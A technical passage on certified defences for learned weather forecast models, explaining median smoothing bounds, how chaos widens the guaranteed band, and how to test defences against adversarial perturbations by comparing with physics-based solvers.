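A certified defence comes with a proof that no perturbation within some limit can change the output by more than a stated amount, so a stronger attack within that limit can't break the guarantee. The most widely used method for large classifiers is randomised smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter developed in 2019. It adds random noise to many copies of a picture, classifies each one and takes a majority vote. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ in every pixel and 99% of all possible noisy copies would get the label "cat", no perturbation with a Euclidean length below $2.33\sigma$ can change that majority label.

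A forecast is a number, so there is no vote. An average of the noisy forecasts isn't a good substitute, because a few enormous values can shift it a long way. Chiang and colleagues (2020), in "Detection as Regression", use the median, originally to certify the positions of the boxes that an object detector draws. Let $m(x)$ be the median of the forecasts from noisy copies of the state $x$, and let $q_p(x)$ be the value that a fraction $p$ of those forecasts fall below. If $r$ is the length of the perturbation divided by $\sigma$, then

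$$q_{\Phi_N(-r)}(x)\ \le\ m(x+\delta)\ \le\ q_{\Phi_N(r)}(x),$$

where $\Phi_N$ is the normal distribution function.

For a perturbation half as long as the noise scale, $\Phi_N(0.5)$ is 0.69, so the shifted median lies between the 31st and 69th percentiles of the original forecasts. The upper limit holds because the noisy states that lead to forecasts above the 69th percentile make up 31% of the draws, and moving the centre of the noise by half a standard deviation can raise the share of draws in any such set to 50% at most. So no more than half of the new forecasts can exceed the old 69th percentile, and the new median can't be above it. The argument works for any model, including a physics-based one.

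The bound weakens quickly as the perturbation grows. At 5.6 times the noise scale, it guarantees only that the median lies outside the most extreme hundred-millionth of the forecasts at either end. Confirming this with 95% confidence would take about 280 million forecasts for each end, so the bound is useless in practice at that size. With 50 forecasts, one can certify perturbations only up to about 1.6 times the noise scale.

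If the smoothing noise equals the typical analysis error, the ratio is 5.6 under one reading of the GenCast budget and 157 under the other. Reducing the ratio from 157 to one half would require noise more than 300 times the typical analysis error, or about 300 K for temperature, which would make any forecast useless.

#### Noise that looks like analysis error

Median smoothing closely resembles an ensemble started from perturbed states, because in both the forecaster runs the model from many slightly different starting states and looks at the spread of the results. But an ordinary ensemble doesn't automatically have median smoothing's guaranteed bound on the effect of falsified inputs. The proof needs random Gaussian noise with a known covariance, while forecasting centres deliberately include fast-growing patterns in their perturbations. The noise inside GenCast and AIFS ENS provides no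 such bound either, however many members the ensemble has.

The same bound holds when the noise is correlated between points. If the noise has the covariance $P$ of natural analysis errors, the length of the perturbation is measured in the weighted norm $\|\delta\|_P$. In the earlier example of a falsified wind reading, the change to the analysis had a weighted norm of 1. With noise as large as the natural errors, the ensemble median would therefore be guaranteed to stay between the 16th and 84th percentiles. This bound is meaningful against an attacker who controls a single instrument, but an attacker with 100 independent instruments of this kind could reach a norm of 10, where the bound again guarantees almost nothing.

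#### What chaos does to the band

The bound still holds when the weather is chaotic, but the band gets wider. Suppose the noise changes the initial wind by 0.5 m/s and the attacker can change it by 0.25 m/s. If wind differences double every two days, the forecasts have a standard deviation of 2 m/s after four days and 8 m/s after eight. The guaranteed band extends half a standard deviation on each side of the median, so it widens from ±1 m/s to ±4 m/s. In this linear example, the band is exactly as wide as it needs to be, because a falsification of 0.25 m/s changes the outcome by 1 m/s after four days and 4 m/s after eight. Once the forecasts differ as much as unrelated weather maps do, the band covers the middle 38% of the winds that are usual for the season, and the certificate gives no information about the particular day.

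The band can also be wide in a short forecast if the ensemble splits between two distinct outcomes. Suppose 60% of the members forecast no rain for a city and the rest forecast 80 mm. The median and the 31st percentile are both zero, but the 69th percentile is 80 mm, so the guarantee allows either outcome.

The certificate concerns tamper resistance and not faithfulness, so a network that ignores its input gets a band of zero width.

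Liu and colleagues (2023) applied smoothing to forecasts in "Robust Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting". Their attacker alters the past records of a few series, such as the electricity use of some customers, to worsen the forecast for another. Because the altered records are false, it is right to judge the forecast against a fixed reference. The researchers also tested training the forecaster together with a second network that learns to produce attacks. As with the thirteen broken defences, success against the attacks used in training isn't enough. An adaptive test has to attack the finished forecaster and, for the smoothed version, average the gradient over many draws of noise.

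### How to test a defence of a forecast model

Most of the rules for testing defences of image classifiers also apply to forecast models. The tester should attack the whole system as it will be used, including any denoiser, ensemble or monitor, and should design the attack after studying how the defence works. Mahendran and colleagues suggest that combining several models may make an attack harder, since one perturbation would have to fool most of them. But two of the thirteen defences broken in 2020 were ensembles, so the tester has to attack all the members together.

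The attack should also include kinds of perturbation that the defence wasn't trained on. For Burgers' equation, a gradient attack could change all 64 values, with a limit on the total size of the changes. A detector needs a stated false-alarm rate, preferably measured over several years of real analyses that include severe storms.

Carlini and Wagner warn against relying on handwritten digits to test defences, because several defences that looked useful on digits did nothing for colour photographs. Tests on one-dimensional equations may mislead in the same way. The heat equation smooths out differences over time, so a defence that weakens a network's response can do well on it. The same defence could ruin a weather forecast, in which some small differences have to grow.

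#### Running the physics from the same input

To test a forecast model, unlike a classifier, the tester also needs to run a physics-based model from the same original and perturbed inputs. The tester can then compare how much the perturbation changed each model's forecast.

Suppose an attack raises the forecast wind over a city by 30 m/s. If the solver's forecast rises by only 2 m/s from the same altered state, nearly all of the change is an error in the network, and better training might remove it. If the solver's forecast rises by 25 m/s, the network is responding much as the atmosphere would, and making it less sensitive would make it a less accurate model of the atmosphere. The defence then has to protect the observations, through better checks, more independent instruments or tighter security.

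Mahendran and colleagues similarly recommend that adversarial training add perturbed states to the training data only where a small change alters the forecast greatly when it shouldn't. Those cases can be identified only from the physics or another trusted source.

Imgrund and colleagues discuss running a physics-based model as a check whenever a learned model predicts extreme weather. They object that this would miss an attack that hides a storm, since a calm forecast wouldn't trigger the check. Disagreement between the models also wouldn't prove an attack, because the learned model may be more accurate. Neither objection applies in the laboratory, where the tester knows the perturbation and can run both models with and without it.

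Running the solver is complicated because the perturbed state may be unbalanced and the two models use different grids and variables. The tester should therefore convert the original and perturbed states in the same way, and check how much of the perturbation is left afterwards. If most of it is gone, a weak response from the solver is poor evidence about the network. If the perturbation survives the conversion but fades in the first hours of the forecast, the fading is part of the solver's physical response. A second solver would help to show how much the result depends on the first one's errors. For forecasts long enough for chaos to amplify tiny numerical differences, the tester would have to compare ensembles instead of single runs.

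A stricter test would also search for the perturbation that most degrades the solver's forecast. Mahendran and colleagues consider attacks on physics-based models infeasible because of the time and cost. That seems too strong, since ECMWF computes its singular vectors from the same kind of derivative an attacker would need. Searching for the largest difference between the two models is harder. Sun notes that the method works for any regression problem in which a trusted source supplies both the true outputs and their derivatives, but for weather the solver only approximates such a source.

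Once someone has found an attack on a learned model, the basic check requires only two runs of a physics-based model, one from the original state and one from the altered state. A forecasting centre that operates both kinds of model already does the first run every day.
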